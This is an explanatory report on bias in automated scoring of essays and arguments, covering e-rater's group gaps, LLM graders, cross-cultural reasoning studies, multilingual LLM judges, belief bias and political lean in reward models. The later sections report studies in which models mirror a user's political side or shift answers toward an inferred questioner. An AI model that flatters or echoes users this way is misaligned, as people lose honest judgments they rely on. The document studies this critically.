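Testing companies have used computers to mark argumentative essays for decades, so essay scoring is the longest-running example of an automatic standard applied to writers from many backgrounds. In most comparisons, the machines give each social group nearly the same average mark as human examiners do. In a few, they mark a group much higher or much lower. But the human marks reflect one tradition's idea of a good essay, and philosophers and psychologists disagree about how much of that idea other traditions share.

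### What an essay-scoring program measures

*Automated Evaluation of Writing* (Beigman Klebanov and Madnani, 2020) traces machine scoring of essays to Ellis Page. In 1966 he used 32 measurable features of 276 high-school essays to predict the marks people had given them, and his predictions had a correlation of 0.65 with those marks. The Educational Testing Service (ETS), the American non-profit that runs the GRE graduate-school entrance exam and the TOEFL English test, began using a program called e-rater on GRE essays in 2008.

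*The Research Foundation for the GRE® revised General Test* (Wendler and Bridgeman, 2014), a volume of ETS research, describes e-rater's score as a weighted sum of features such as grammatical errors, word length and the sophistication of the vocabulary. "Organisation" is the number of distinct parts the program finds in the essay, and "development" is their average length. An essay with many long parts therefore scores well on both, whether or not those parts support its conclusion.

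The GRE set two essays. In the "issue" essay, candidates took a position on a general question. In the "argument" essay, they criticised a short argument, for example by finding its unstated assumptions. This second task is close to what an argument-quality filter would have to do. On issue essays, e-rater's scores correlated with an examiner's marks at 0.79, compared with 0.74 for a second examiner's marks. On argument essays, the correlations were 0.76 for e-rater and 0.79 for the second examiner. The difference is small, but e-rater did relatively worse on the task that depends more on logic.

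ETS also tried adding two features that compare an essay's vocabulary with that of good and bad essays on the same question. These features barely improved the predictions for issue essays, and the researchers concluded that the examiners had paid little attention to content. That conclusion is too strong, because vocabulary is a poor measure of content and a program could predict marks for reasoning largely from the quality of the writing, as with the logicality marks in *CuraWeb*.

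### Where e-rater and the examiners disagree

Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali (2014), in *Comparison of Human and Machine Scoring of Essays*, summarise a study they first published in 2012. They compared e-rater's scores with examiners' marks by country, ethnicity and sex, and found that the averages were almost identical for most groups. The main exception was mainland China, where issue essays averaged 3.74 from e-rater and 3.29 from people on a six-point scale. A later ETS study in the same volume found a similar pattern in issue essays from 2009 and 2010:

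| Group | Average mark from people | Average mark from e-rater | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainland China | 2.96 | 3.41 | +0.68 |
| India | 2.99 | 3.06 | +0.09 |
| Taiwan | 2.76 | 2.73 | −0.06 |
| White | 4.00 | 3.97 | −0.04 |
| Hispanic | 3.72 | 3.68 | −0.05 |
| Asian | 3.50 | 3.59 | +0.09 |
| African American | 3.53 | 3.46 | −0.09 |

A shift of 0.68 standard deviations would move an essay from the middle of its group to about the 75th percentile. Taiwan shares a language with mainland China but shows no such gap, so Bridgeman and colleagues looked for a cultural explanation. They suggest that coaching schools on the mainland teach candidates to memorise long passages of correct, all-purpose prose. Examiners mark such passages down as off-topic, but e-rater could not recognise them. The later study fits this account, since its essays from mainland China were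 longer than average, had more parts and used more sophisticated words, although they also contained more errors.

On argument essays, African American candidates received an average score of 3.3 from human raters and 3.1 from the e-rater program. Experts re-marked some of the essays on which human and e-rater scores differed most, and concluded that e-rater penalized language errors too lightly, gave too much credit for length and sometimes gave too little for content. The researchers found no difference between the sexes large enough to concern them.

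ETS limited the damage by using e-rater only as a check on human examiners, who alone determined the final mark. If e-rater's score differed from the examiner's by more than half a point, a second person read the essay. ETS expected that 41% of issue essays and 47% of argument essays would still need a second reader. People could not check billions of web pages this way, so a filter's errors would go uncorrected.

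### Language models as examiners

Large language models have since been used for the same task. The Hechinger Report, an American education news outlet, describes a 2024 experiment in which Matt Johnson and Mo Zhang of ETS had GPT-4o score 13,121 argumentative essays by students in grades 8 to 12. The essays came from PERSUADE 2.0, a public collection that expert raters had already scored on a scale of 1 to 6. GPT-4o's scores averaged 2.8 and the human raters' averaged 3.7. The difference was about 0.9 points for white, Black and Hispanic students, but about 1.1 for Asian American students, whose essays averaged 4.3 from the human raters and 3.2 from GPT-4o.

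The extra penalty that Asian Americans appear to receive, which the ETS researchers thought large enough to matter, may fall on high marks rather than on an ethnic group. GPT-4o gave only three essays a 6, where people had given 732. Over the whole set, it awarded an average of 1.8 points above the minimum of 1, two thirds of the 2.7 that people awarded. People gave Asian Americans an average of 4.3, which is 3.3 points above the minimum. Reducing those 3.3 points to two thirds gives an average mark of 3.2, exactly what GPT-4o awarded. Comparing individual essays with the same human mark would settle whether GPT-4o marked Asian Americans lower than other students.

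A filter would suffer less from such squeezing than a school would, because a filter uses only the order of the scores.

Johnson and Zhang gave GPT-4o no marked examples, but Burleigh, Holmes and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Limitations and Bias in ChatGPT Essay Scores*, gave it one example for each mark and the share of essays that had received that mark. With this information, its average score for each ethnic group was close to the human average on about 5,200 essays by American students. It still gave no 6s and too many 3s and 4s. The largest gap between ethnic groups in its scores was 0.71 standard deviations, between Black and Asian or Pacific Islander students, and the human marks differed in the same direction. The gap between the sexes was only 0.08 standard deviations.

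In a third study, *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, Gayed (2026) trained Google's Gemma 3 on 480 marked essays and ran it on 12,100 others from the TOEFL. The model put 78% of them in the same band (low, medium or high) as the examiners had. But within each band, it gave higher scores to writers with European first languages than to those with East Asian ones.

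Part of that gap would appear even if the model were fair. The public data contain only the bands, and the medium band covers every mark from 2.5 to 3.5. Examiners put 61% of German speakers' essays in the high band and only 17% of Japanese speakers'. The German speakers' essays in the medium band were therefore probably nearer the top of it, and a fair model would score them higher. Without the original marks, nobody can tell how much of the gap is bias.

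The direction of the errors also depends on the system. e-rater overrated essays from mainland China, while Gayed's model, if the gap is real, underrated East Asian writers. The Hechinger Report mentions another scoring program, built on the older language model BERT, that gave Asian Americans higher scores than human raters did. A developer who audited one labelling model would therefore learn little about the bias of another.

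### Are the human marks a fair yardstick?

In all these studies, fairness means agreement with human scores. In the ETS table, e-rater's marks differ from the examiners' by less than a tenth of a point for both white and African American candidates, but the examiners' average marks for those two groups differ by almost half a point. If any of that gap reflects bias, a machine that copied the examiners perfectly would reproduce the bias and still count as fair by this standard.

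Ramineni and Williamson (2018), in *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e‐rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans*, asked whether e-rater, the human raters or both were responsible for the differences. They found that the layout of the marking scale strongly influenced the human raters. ETS also lists leniency and severity among the known errors of human raters. If essays are assigned to raters at random, these errors should roughly even out between groups, but a preference that every rater learned in the same training would not.

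How much of the gap between groups is about style? Kunievsky and Pertusi (2026), in *Content vs. Form*, tried to measure this for rich and poor students, again with the PERSUADE essays. Better-off students scored 0.67 points higher on the scale from 1 to 6. The researchers had a language model rewrite each essay several times, changing the wording and polish but keeping the argument. They also trained two models to predict human marks, one on the essays of better-off students and one on those of poorer students. By comparing predicted marks for the originals and the rewrites, they split the gap into three parts:

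gap = difference in content + difference in style + difference in scoring standards

0.67 ≈ 0.46 + 0.17 + 0.03

By this estimate, content accounts for 69% of the gap, style for 26%, and different treatment of the same text for 5%. The share due to style grew from around 25% in grade 6 to over 40% in grade 11. The estimate assumes that the rewrites left the argument intact and that content and style contribute independently, so that good prose never makes a weak argument look stronger.

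This suggests that most of what examiners reward is more than polish, which is fairly good news for argument filters. It also limits how much rewording every document in the same style before scoring it can help. Kunievsky and Pertusi found that rewriting raised poorer students' predicted marks but left most of the gap in place.

However, "content" in this study includes how a student structures and develops an argument. If examiners expect every student to use a particular structure, students who learned another way to argue will lose marks for content. The third term would stay small because the examiners would be applying the same rule to everyone.

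One of the marked examples in Burleigh and colleagues' prompt partly illustrates that rule. The task was to judge how well an article's author supports the idea of exploring Venus. In the sample essay with the top mark, the writer criticises the author for using personal pronouns and informal words such as "probably" and "maybe". The examiners may have admired the essay for other reasons. Still, "probably" is often the accurate word for a claim about a future space mission, and a model might learn from this example to prefer overconfident prose.

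### Whose standard is it?

In *Fallacies* (1970), the Australian philosopher Charles Hamblin complained that textbooks had handed down much the same list of fallacies since Aristotle, with stock examples that would deceive nobody and no theory of what the fallacies had in common. In his own account, whether a move in an argument is legitimate depends on the rules of the dialogue and on what the participants have already accepted. His complaint about textbooks still applies to fallacy detectors that learn from quiz questions and a popular website's definitions. Hamblin was criticizing the lists, though, and did not think that all arguments were equally good.

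Janice Moulton's *A Paradigm of Philosophy* (1983) criticises what she called the adversary method, the assumption that the best way to test a claim is to expose it to the strongest possible opposition. She argued that it leads philosophers to mistake aggression for competence, which works against women because people judge aggression in them differently. She also argued that it distorts reasoning. The method suits single claims that a counterexample can refute, but is much less suited to comparing whole systems of ideas or explaining a view to someone who has no objection yet. A rubric that takes marks off every text without a rebuttal would have the same bias, and would penalise even a patient explanation that had no objection to answer.

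Catherine Hundleby applied Moulton's argument to critical-thinking textbooks in *The Authority of the Fallacies Approach to Argument Evaluation* (2010). She found that they tend to present fallacy labels as final judgments and to treat defeating an argument as the goal, so students get little practice in repairing arguments. A defender of the approach can reply that this is a fault of teaching, and that scholars use critical questions to invite the arguer to supply what is missing. A filter, however, deletes the page without giving the writer a chance to add the missing premise.

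Political theorists have made a related case about public debate. In *Against Deliberation* (1997), Lynn Sanders cited research on American juries, where higher-status people tend to speak more and have more influence. She argued that asking everyone to be calm, reasoned and concerned with the common good does not correct this, and that it counts against people whose complaint is angry or particular to them. She proposed giving more room to testimony, in which people describe how things look from their position. Iris Marion Young, in *Communication and the Other* (1996), added greeting, rhetoric and storytelling. Greeting means the courtesies people use to acknowledge one another before they disagree. Stories can show listeners why something matters to people whose lives are unlike theirs.

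More recently, Ramsoomair (2025) extended this line of thought to language models in *Pressing Matters*. The paper argues that these models smooth away "epistemic friction", the philosopher José Medina's term for the productive clash between different points of view, because their training data over-represents dominant groups. Ramsoomair relies on philosophy and examples and doesn't measure how much friction a model removes. Ramsoomair also repeats a caution from other standpoint theorists that a marginal position can help people notice what others miss but does not by itself make them right.

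Sanders and Young's argument is an objection to a rater that gives every story a low mark, but not to one that rejects a general conclusion drawn from a single story, such as the one about the sister who gave up coffee. Young herself accepted that people can manipulate others with stories, as they can with arguments.

Greetings and other polite sentences contain no premises, so each one lowers a score based on the density of reasoning. A filter that uses such a score could leave a model with many arguments but few examples of how people disagree and stay on good terms.

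### Experiments on contradiction and evidence

The critics mostly describe differences within Western societies. The best-known claim about differences between cultures comes from Kaiping Peng and Richard Nisbett, who argued in *Culture, Dialectics, and Reasoning About Contradiction* (1999) that Chinese people tend to look for some truth on both sides of a contradiction, while Americans tend to choose a side.

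In one experiment, American and Chinese students rated the plausibility of research findings that pointed in opposite directions. One pair concerned whether a crowded prison should keep its older inmates or release them first. Some students saw one finding and others saw both. Seeing both gave American students more confidence in the stronger finding than seeing it alone, while it gave Chinese students more confidence in the weaker one. Neither response makes much sense, because contrary evidence is no reason to trust a finding more, whether that finding is strong or weak. So even if the difference is real, it doesn't support the idea that each culture has its own valid logic.

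The difference may not be real. Peng and Nisbett had also reported that Chinese students were fonder of proverbs that contain a contradiction, such as "too humble is half proud". Friedman, Chen and Vaid repeated this test in *Proverb Preferences Across Cultures* (2006) with proverbs whose wording was equally pleasing, and found no such difference. In *Do Easterners and Westerners Treat Contradiction Differently?* (2015), Hugo Mercier and colleagues ran versions of two of the original experiments and a new one, and found that Chinese and French participants behaved much alike. This counts against a general difference between East and West, though it does not rule out something peculiar to the United States.

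People in neighbouring countries can differ in how much the quality of evidence affects whether it persuades them. Jos Hornikx and Hans Hoeken compared Dutch and French students in *Cultural Differences in the Persuasiveness of Evidence Types and Evidence Quality* (2007). The Dutch students found strong evidence, such as the opinion of an expert speaking within his or her own field, more persuasive than weak evidence. The French students were less sensitive to the difference. In a later study by Hornikx and ter Haar, German participants were not sensitive to the quality of statistical evidence.

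These experiments measured persuasion, which is part of effectiveness. A French student who finds an expert from the wrong field as convincing as one from the right field probably just overlooked the field, and might well change their mind if someone pointed it out. The results are a good reason not to use one country's persuasiveness ratings as a standard for the whole web, but they are much weaker evidence that cogency varies across cultures.

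### The case for shared standards

Mercier made the fullest case for universality in *On the Universality of Argumentative Reasoning* (2011). He argued that human reasoning evolved for persuading others and judging what they say, so people everywhere should be able to do both. He addressed three kinds of contrary evidence, including the contradiction experiments, in which he found no difference in the basic ways people reason, and the old claim that East Asian societies never developed argument, which he rejected by pointing to elaborate debates in Chinese history.

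The remaining evidence came from the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria, who in the 1930s gave logical puzzles to illiterate villagers in Central Asia. He told them that all bears in the far north are white and that a certain place is in the far north, then asked what colour the bears there were. Many replied that they had never been there and couldn't say. Mercier pointed to later research in which people without schooling did very well on such puzzles once they agreed to reason from someone else's premises. The villagers had the skill but didn't use it here because they followed a rule of speaking only about what they had seen.

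Later experiments support him. Castelain and colleagues (2016) found that group discussion improved answers to reasoning tasks in an indigenous Maya community in Guatemala, as it does among Western students. This suggests that people there could recognise better arguments. But the tasks had correct answers, and people who share this ability may still disagree on hard cases.

Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford offered a shared standard in mathematical form in *The Rationality of Informal Argumentation* (2007). On their account, an argument is strong to the extent that its evidence should change a reasonable person's degree of belief, which Bayes' theorem determines:

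odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence if the claim is true) / P(evidence if the claim is false)

The last fraction measures the strength of the evidence and doesn't depend on the argument's form. One textbook fallacy is the argument from ignorance, as in *this drug is safe, because nobody has found any harm.* Suppose a trial detects 20% of harmful drugs and never raises a false alarm. A clean result is certain if the drug is safe and has a probability of 0.8 if it is harmful, so one clean trial multiplies the odds that the drug is safe by 1/0.8, or 1.25. Someone who began with a 50% belief that the drug is safe should move to about 56%. Twenty independent clean trials multiply the odds by about 87 and should move the same person from 50% to about 99%. The arguments from one trial and from twenty have the same form, and a detector that flagged both would be wrong about the second.

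This account also separates disagreement about the conclusion from disagreement about the strength of the argument. A reader who at first gave the drug only a 10% chance of being safe should give it about 91% after the twenty trials. The two readers reach different conclusions but agree about how strong the argument is. Readers disagree about strength when they put different numbers into the fraction. People whose government has lied to them about medicines may think a clean official report nearly as likely for a harmful drug as for a safe one. For them the report is weak evidence, and that judgment is consistent with Bayes' theorem.

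Hatice Karaslaan and colleagues tested a version of this idea in *Cross-Cultural Differences in Informal Argumentation* (2018). Turkish speakers choose between verb endings that show whether they witnessed an event or only heard or inferred it, while English speakers have to add a word such as "apparently". The researchers had Turkish and English participants judge dialogues that varied this marking and the speaker's reliability. The two groups responded differently to each factor, but the same Bayesian model fitted both groups well, with different values for its inputs. Both groups seemed to combine evidence by the same rule, but the weight they gave to a particular kind of evidence depended on their language or culture. A flexible model can fit many patterns, so the good fit alone doesn't prove the rule is universal.

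Even with a correct theory of argument, a filter's labelling model would still have to choose numbers for questions such as how far to trust an official report, and it would apply the same numbers to everyone's pages.

### Standards that look shared and standards that vary

Scholars in traditions that developed largely apart identified some of the same errors in argument. The Chinese word for contradiction, *maodun*, means "spear and shield". It comes from a story in the *Han Feizi*, a book from the third century BC, about a trader who boasts that his spear can pierce anything and that nothing can pierce his shield. The faulty reasons listed in the *Nyāya Sūtra*, a founding text of Indian logic, include one that contradicts the thesis and one that needs proof as much as the thesis does. Western textbooks call the second begging the question. These texts record what scholars thought, not direct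 evidence of how ordinary speakers reasoned, but they make it hard to dismiss consistency as a Western preference.

Taken with the experiments, this allows a rough sorting:

| Standard | Shared or varying? | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Do not contradict yourself | Looks shared | The Chinese and Indian texts; similar results for Chinese and French participants |
| Do not assume what you set out to prove | Looks shared | The Indian and Western lists of errors |
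| Give more weight to better evidence | Shared as a rule, uneven in practice | One Bayesian model for Turkish and English participants; weaker effects of quality among French and German ones |
| How far to trust a given source | Varies | Different inputs to the Bayesian model; people's different experience of institutions |
| Whether to argue from what you haven't seen | Varies with schooling and setting | Luria's villagers |
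| Explicit premises, expected structure, rebuttals | Probably varies | Moulton's critique; the effect of first language on how people organise essays |
| Tone, hedging, stories and courtesies | Varies | Sanders and Young; school marking conventions |

A cautious developer could limit a filter to the tests in the first two rows, deleting only pages that contradict themselves or use circular arguments. That filter would be the easiest to defend to people from different traditions, but it would keep most bad arguments, including the coffee story, which would pass both tests.

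Even the standards that cultures share need to be applied carefully. A writer may set out both sides of a question before deciding between them, and a small classifier might easily mistake this for self-contradiction.

### Judges in other languages

A rater also has to apply its standard equally well in every language it reads. Zhou, Luo and colleagues tested this in *Fairness or Fluency?* (January 2026) with seven LLM judges, including OpenAI's GPT-5.1. They used 11,478 exam questions that professional translators had put into 14 languages besides English. For each question, the judge saw a right answer and a wrong one and had to choose the better one.

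The judges did best in European languages, worse in Asian ones and worst in Swahili and Yoruba, the only two African languages in the test. The amount of training text doesn't fully explain this, since the judges did better in Italian than in Japanese or Chinese, which are more common on the web. The gap between English and other languages was smallest in mathematics and engineering and largest in subjects such as psychology, business and economics, which are mostly what everyday argument is about.

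When the question and only one of the two answers were in English, most judges favoured the English answer, whether or not it was correct, even though the prompt included an instruction to disregard the answers' language. Zhou and colleagues tested whether the judges were simply favouring text that was more predictable to them. Predictability explained some of the preference but left much of it unexplained, especially for low-resource languages such as Yoruba.

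Choosing the right answer to an exam question is a different task from rating an argument, and a judge can choose wrongly because it doesn't know the subject. The questions also began as an English-language exam, so some of the difficulty with social subjects may come from asking about one society in the language of another. But a judge that misunderstands a Yoruba text, or lacks the knowledge to check its premises, is unlikely to rate its reasoning well.

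Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested whether LLM judges give the same verdict on the same content in different languages. Across five models, five tasks and 25 languages, agreement between languages averaged about 0.3 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters. Some of the low values are misleading, because kappa becomes unstable when nearly every verdict is the same. All the answers were correct, and on one task GPT-3.5 accepted 97.7% of them but had a kappa of only 0.14. On average, its verdicts in any two languages can have differed on at most about 5% of those answers.

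Other low kappa values point to a real problem. On the same task, Llama 3.3, the model that supplied Meta-rater's labels, accepted 79% of the answers with a kappa of 0.07, so which answers it rejected depended almost entirely on the language. Agreement was generally higher when the models answered yes or no than when they graded from 1 to 5, and combining several models also made the verdicts more consistent.

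A developer could set a separate threshold for each language so that a filter wouldn't delete most of a language because its pages score lower on average. This works only if the scores distinguish better pages from worse ones within that language. In Yoruba and Swahili, two of the judges in Zhou and colleagues' study performed close to chance when choosing between right and wrong answers, and no threshold could make such scores useful for filtering.

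## Political slant in models trained to judge truth

Even a rater that understands everything it reads may give higher marks to arguments whose conclusions it already accepts, a tendency psychologists call belief bias. If a labelling model leans to one political side, this bias could make a filter meant to select for argument quality select for opinions instead. Language models tend to lean left when researchers question them. In one experiment, researchers found a political lean even in models they had trained only to tell true statements from false ones. It is much less clear why this happens or how much it would affect marks for arguments.

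### Judging an argument by its conclusion

Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, gave students short arguments, most of them embedded in a news-style passage, and asked whether the conclusion followed. In one case the premises were that no addictive things are inexpensive and that some cigarettes are inexpensive. It follows that some cigarettes are not addictive, which most people don't believe. It does not follow that some addictive things are not cigarettes, which nearly everyone believes. (The premises leave open the possibility that expensive cigarettes are the only addictive things.)

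The table shows how many students said that the conclusion followed.

| Argument | Experiment 1 (24 students) | Experiment 2 (64 students) | Experiment 3 (32 students) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable conclusion | 92% | 86% | 91% |
| Valid, unbelievable conclusion | 46% | 62% | 53% |
| Invalid, believable conclusion | 92% | 66% | 67% |
| Invalid, unbelievable conclusion | 8% | 13% | 6% |

In the first experiment, students accepted bad arguments for believable conclusions twice as often as good arguments for unbelievable ones. In the third, Evans and colleagues told students to say yes if and only if the conclusion followed from the passage, and repeated this at the end of the instructions, but the believability of the conclusion still had a large effect on students' answers.

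Trippas, Kellen and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, reanalysed 22 studies with 993 participants and found that, in general, believable conclusions did not change how well people told valid arguments from invalid ones. They mostly made people more willing to accept an argument, whether or not it was valid, though the pattern varied with reasoning ability.

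This is the less harmful kind of bias for a filter. In effect, it lowers the passing score for arguments whose conclusions the rater favors. Such a rater could still rank ten arguments for a carbon tax correctly, but it would make mistakes when comparing them with ten arguments against the tax.

### Belief bias in language models

*How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) cites several studies that found the same bias in language models, both in syllogisms and in other forms of inference. The best models may now be largely free of it, at least on short formal problems. In *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025) gave 160 syllogisms to 14 models and measured the gap in accuracy between cases where logic and belief agreed and cases where they conflicted. The gap was under two points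 for the four most accurate models, which included Gemini 2.5 Pro. It was 31.6 points for Llama 3.3 70B, the model that supplied Meta-rater's labels, and 46.9 points for the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B.

The two large gaps exaggerate the bias. About three quarters of the conclusions counted as unbelievable, including nonsense about "zimons" and "glorps". According to the published counts, a model that rejected every argument would therefore score 78% when logic and belief agreed and 26% when they conflicted. That is a gap of 52 points without any belief bias. Llama 3.2 3B accepted only 16% of the valid arguments, so most of its gap probably comes from rejecting nearly everything. By the same calculation, a general tendency to reject arguments accounts for about 23 of the 31.6 points in Llama 3.3 70B's gap.

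A 2026 competition avoided this problem with 960 syllogisms, which the organisers balanced across the four combinations of validity and believability (*FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11*, 2026). One of the entries, *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), still reports a strong effect of believability in Qwen 3 4B, a small model. A developer who chose a small labelling model to save money would run a greater risk of this bias.

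### Reward models trained on truth

The experiment that links truth with politics is now two years old and used small models. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, trained reward models, which give a text a single score that developers can use to steer another model's training. Each one learned to score a true statement above a false one. The researchers used four collections of statements:

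- *TruthfulQA* has questions that tempt language models into false answers.
- *FEVER* has claims about people, places and other subjects, based on Wikipedia.
- *SciQ* has science questions.
- The team's own set has 4,000 simple facts and falsehoods written by GPT-4 and Gemini.

The researchers trained models of three sizes (160 million, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters) on each collection. The models then scored 13,855 pairs of political statements written by GPT-3.5, each with one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement on the same topic. The left-leaning statements got the higher average score in 11 of the 12 combinations of size and collection. Larger models usually leaned further left. Three existing reward models, which other developers had trained on human preferences, also leaned left.

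The lean varied widely by topic. The estimates below for the truth-trained models add the general lean in Fulay and colleagues' regression to the figure for each topic. The units have no fixed meaning, so the estimates are useful only for comparing topics.

| Topic | Score of right-leaning minus left-leaning statements |
|---|---|
| Labour unions | −0.23 |
| LGBTQ+ rights | −0.12 |
| Renewable energy | −0.11 |
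| Immigration | −0.10 |
| Climate change | −0.07 |
| Minimum wage | −0.01 |
| Taxation | +0.03 |
| Death penalty | +0.15 |

The strongest lean in this table is on labour unions, where much of the disagreement is about values, and the models favoured the right on the death penalty. If the models had simply learned to prefer established science, climate change should be near the top, but it stood out only in the models trained on human preferences.

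### Why would a truth score lean left?

Fulay and colleagues found very little political content in their datasets, about 2% in *TruthfulQA* and under 1% in the others, and removed what they found before training. If the slant comes from data, the more likely source is therefore the models' pretraining text, which may link certain political positions with the kind of writing that states facts.

Studies of other models disagree about whether pretraining causes the slant. *The Hidden Bias* (2025) attributes a uniform left lean to training data but does not test that explanation. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) reports that models were close to neutral straight after pretraining and moved left when developers tuned them to follow instructions. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) reports that models that had only been pretrained already leaned left in their policy recommendations,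 though less than chatbots did. If tuning adds most of the lean, a developer might get fairer scores by tuning the model differently, without changing the pretraining data.

Style could also produce the lean. If false statements and right-leaning statements both contained more negations, for instance, a model might learn to give lower scores to statements with negations. Fulay and colleagues tested this with a simple program that uses only sequences of up to three words. It reproduced the lean on their own set of facts but not on the other three sets.

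This test can't detect broader differences in tone, which the political pairs do have. In one published pair, the left-leaning statement is a hopeful prediction that clean energy will create jobs and a more sustainable future, while the right-leaning one is a complaint that subsidies for it distort the market and waste taxpayers' money. A model that had learned to give higher scores to text with the even tone of a science textbook might score these two statements differently regardless of their politics.

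*A real difference in accuracy* might explain the slant. If the left-leaning statements were true more often, a good judge of truth should prefer them. Fulay and colleagues did not check the accuracy of the political statements, and most of the published examples cannot be fact-checked because they say what the law or the government should do, such as whether police should have more power. Accuracy might explain part of the lean on a topic such as renewable energy, but it is a poor explanation for a preference between values.

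Political slant may matter more for real web pages, which contain many factual claims. *From Leniency to Suspicion* (AlDahoul and Zaki, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which deployed assistants rated posts by Republicans as less accurate than posts by Democrats. The assistants could have been biased, or the posts could have differed in accuracy, and ratings of naturally occurring posts alone cannot show which.

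*On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) offers another explanation, that the norms developers train into models, such as avoiding harm, overlap with progressive values. This could apply to the reward models trained on human preferences, but hardly to a model trained on *SciQ*.

A useful control would be to train the same models with the labels reversed, so that falsehoods scored higher. If the lean then moved to the right, the models must have associated truth with left-leaning statements. If it stayed on the left, something else would be the cause, perhaps the wording of the political statements. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have done this or repeated the original experiment with current models.

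### Do current models still lean?

Newer models lean the same way in what they write. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan (2026), in *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses*, asked eight models neutral questions on 28 contested topics drawn from IBM's argument data. They checked which of 243 standard arguments each answer included, which remained when the answer had to be short, and how many words each argument received. All eight models, including Kimi K3 and Grok 4, emphasized economically left and socially libertarian arguments more on all three measures. The economic finding is less certain because only nine of the topics had an economic side. Choosing what to include in an answer is also a different task from grading someone else's argument.

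Other evidence suggests that the lean is less fixed than it looks. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026), six models leaned left by default but moved well to the right when the person asking was a conservative Republican, about eight times as far as they moved left for a progressive. The paper's explanation is that models adapt to whoever they think is asking, and assume by default that this person is on the left. Some of the difference may arise because models that already lean left have less room to move further left.

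Models can also adopt the side a user argues for. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026) tested 13 assistants by having simulated users discuss 38 topics with them in Brazilian Portuguese. When users asked for the assistant's opinion, the typical assistant mirrored the user's side on 50% of topics. When users argued their side without asking for an opinion, this rose to 79%. If a labelling model reacted to web pages in the same way, its marks might be less politically slanted, but they would reward persistence and be a poor measure of quality.

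Slant also depends on how a developer trains a model after pretraining. AlDahoul and Zaki gave models the same fact-checked claims and changed only the poster's job, for example from line cook to accountant. Two models tuned with Tülu 3, an open recipe, became slightly more likely to call a claim false when the poster had a lower-status job. Meta's own tuning of the same pretrained Llama model had no such effect, and none of seven commercial models tested in October 2026 was more likely to call lower-status posters' claims false. The effect was under one percentage point and concerned class, not party, but it shows that two models with the same pretraining can judge speakers differently.

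### What a small lean does to a corpus

A lean that hardly matters in a single judgement can matter a lot in a strict filter. Suppose the web has 1,000 pages on each side of a tax debate, and the arguments are equally good. A rater scores one side 0.2 standard deviations higher than the other. If scores follow a bell curve, the effect depends on how much the developer removes:

| Filter | Favoured side kept | Other side kept |
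|---|---|---|
| Remove the bottom 10% | 917 | 883 |
| Keep the top 10% | 117 | 83 |
| Keep the top 2% | 25 | 15 |

The lenient filter leaves the debate almost balanced, while the strictest keeps about 60% more pages from one side than from the other. The 0.2 figure is invented, since nobody has measured the lean of an argument-quality rater across the web.

If belief bias mainly moves the pass mark, the developer could rank each side's pages separately and keep the same share of each. This would cancel the slant without requiring a better rater, but it assumes that both sides argue equally well on every question. On whether vaccines cause autism, equal shares would keep bad arguments that the filter is meant to remove. Somebody would have to decide which questions count as open, which is also a political decision.

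### Exchanging the sides

Before filtering anything, a developer could test the rater for slant by giving it arguments with the same form but opposing politics. The four arguments below concern an invented country, so the rater has no outside evidence that could make one side's premises more believable.

| | In favour of raising the minimum wage | Against raising it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | One café took on staff after the rise, so the rise created jobs. | One café laid off staff after the rise, so the rise destroyed jobs. |
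| Stronger | Employment grew in 40 of the 50 towns that raised it and in 20 of 50 similar towns that did not, so the rise created jobs. | Employment fell in 40 of the 50 towns that raised it and in 20 of 50 similar towns that did not, so the rise destroyed jobs. |

A fair rater should give both arguments in a row the same mark, and should mark the lower row higher than the upper row. The difference between the columns measures the rater's lean. The difference between the rows measures how well the rater can tell good arguments from bad ones on each side, much as in Evans and colleagues' design. If the differences within pairs have a standard deviation of one mark, 400 pairs give a standard error of 0.05 marks, which is enough to detect a lean of roughly 0.1 marks.

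The developer should run the same pairs through the small classifier, which might have learned to associate pages about unions with high marks. Swapping the sides also changes some of the wording, which could trigger other biases in LLM judges, such as the bias toward novelty that Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026) report in *BIASSCOPE*. Testing several wordings of each pair would help average out these effects.

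In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a similar test for what models write. They gave models the same request about matched subjects, such as socialism and capitalism, and had GPT-5.5 judge whether the two answers used the same tone and framing. Higher scores mean more consistent treatment, and Grok 4.1 Fast scored 47.4%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 40.5%, GPT-5.5 itself 38.0% and Grok 4.3 25.2%. In one example, GPT-5.5 wrote a long critique of Christianity but declined to write what it called a blanket attack on Islam.

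The researchers then trained Qwen3-14B to treat the two sides alike, which raised its score from 20.9% to 61.5%. A developer could perhaps train a rater the same way. But socialism and capitalism have different histories, so fair accounts of the two need not be equally critical. Part of the training rewarded answers that fell midway between a left-leaning and a right-leaning example, and on a factual question the midpoint can be wrong. Pairs built from invented facts avoid this problem, because the developer knows the two arguments are equally good.

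Language models used to measure political slant may be slanted themselves. In *PoliticsBench* (2026), three language models rated a deliberately balanced response, and all three placed it somewhat to the left. With only one such response, the ratings can't show whether the models or the response leaned left. A test that exchanges the political sides in an argument and compares the marks doesn't need a judge to locate the political centre, which is a good reason to prefer it.

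### Standards chosen openly

A developer could instead announce a standard of truth and correct the corpus to match it. In June 2025 Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the chatbot Grok, said that xAI would use Grok to rewrite the whole corpus of human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors, and then retrain on the result. He thought that models trained on uncorrected text absorb too much garbage, which is much the same as the case for argument filters.

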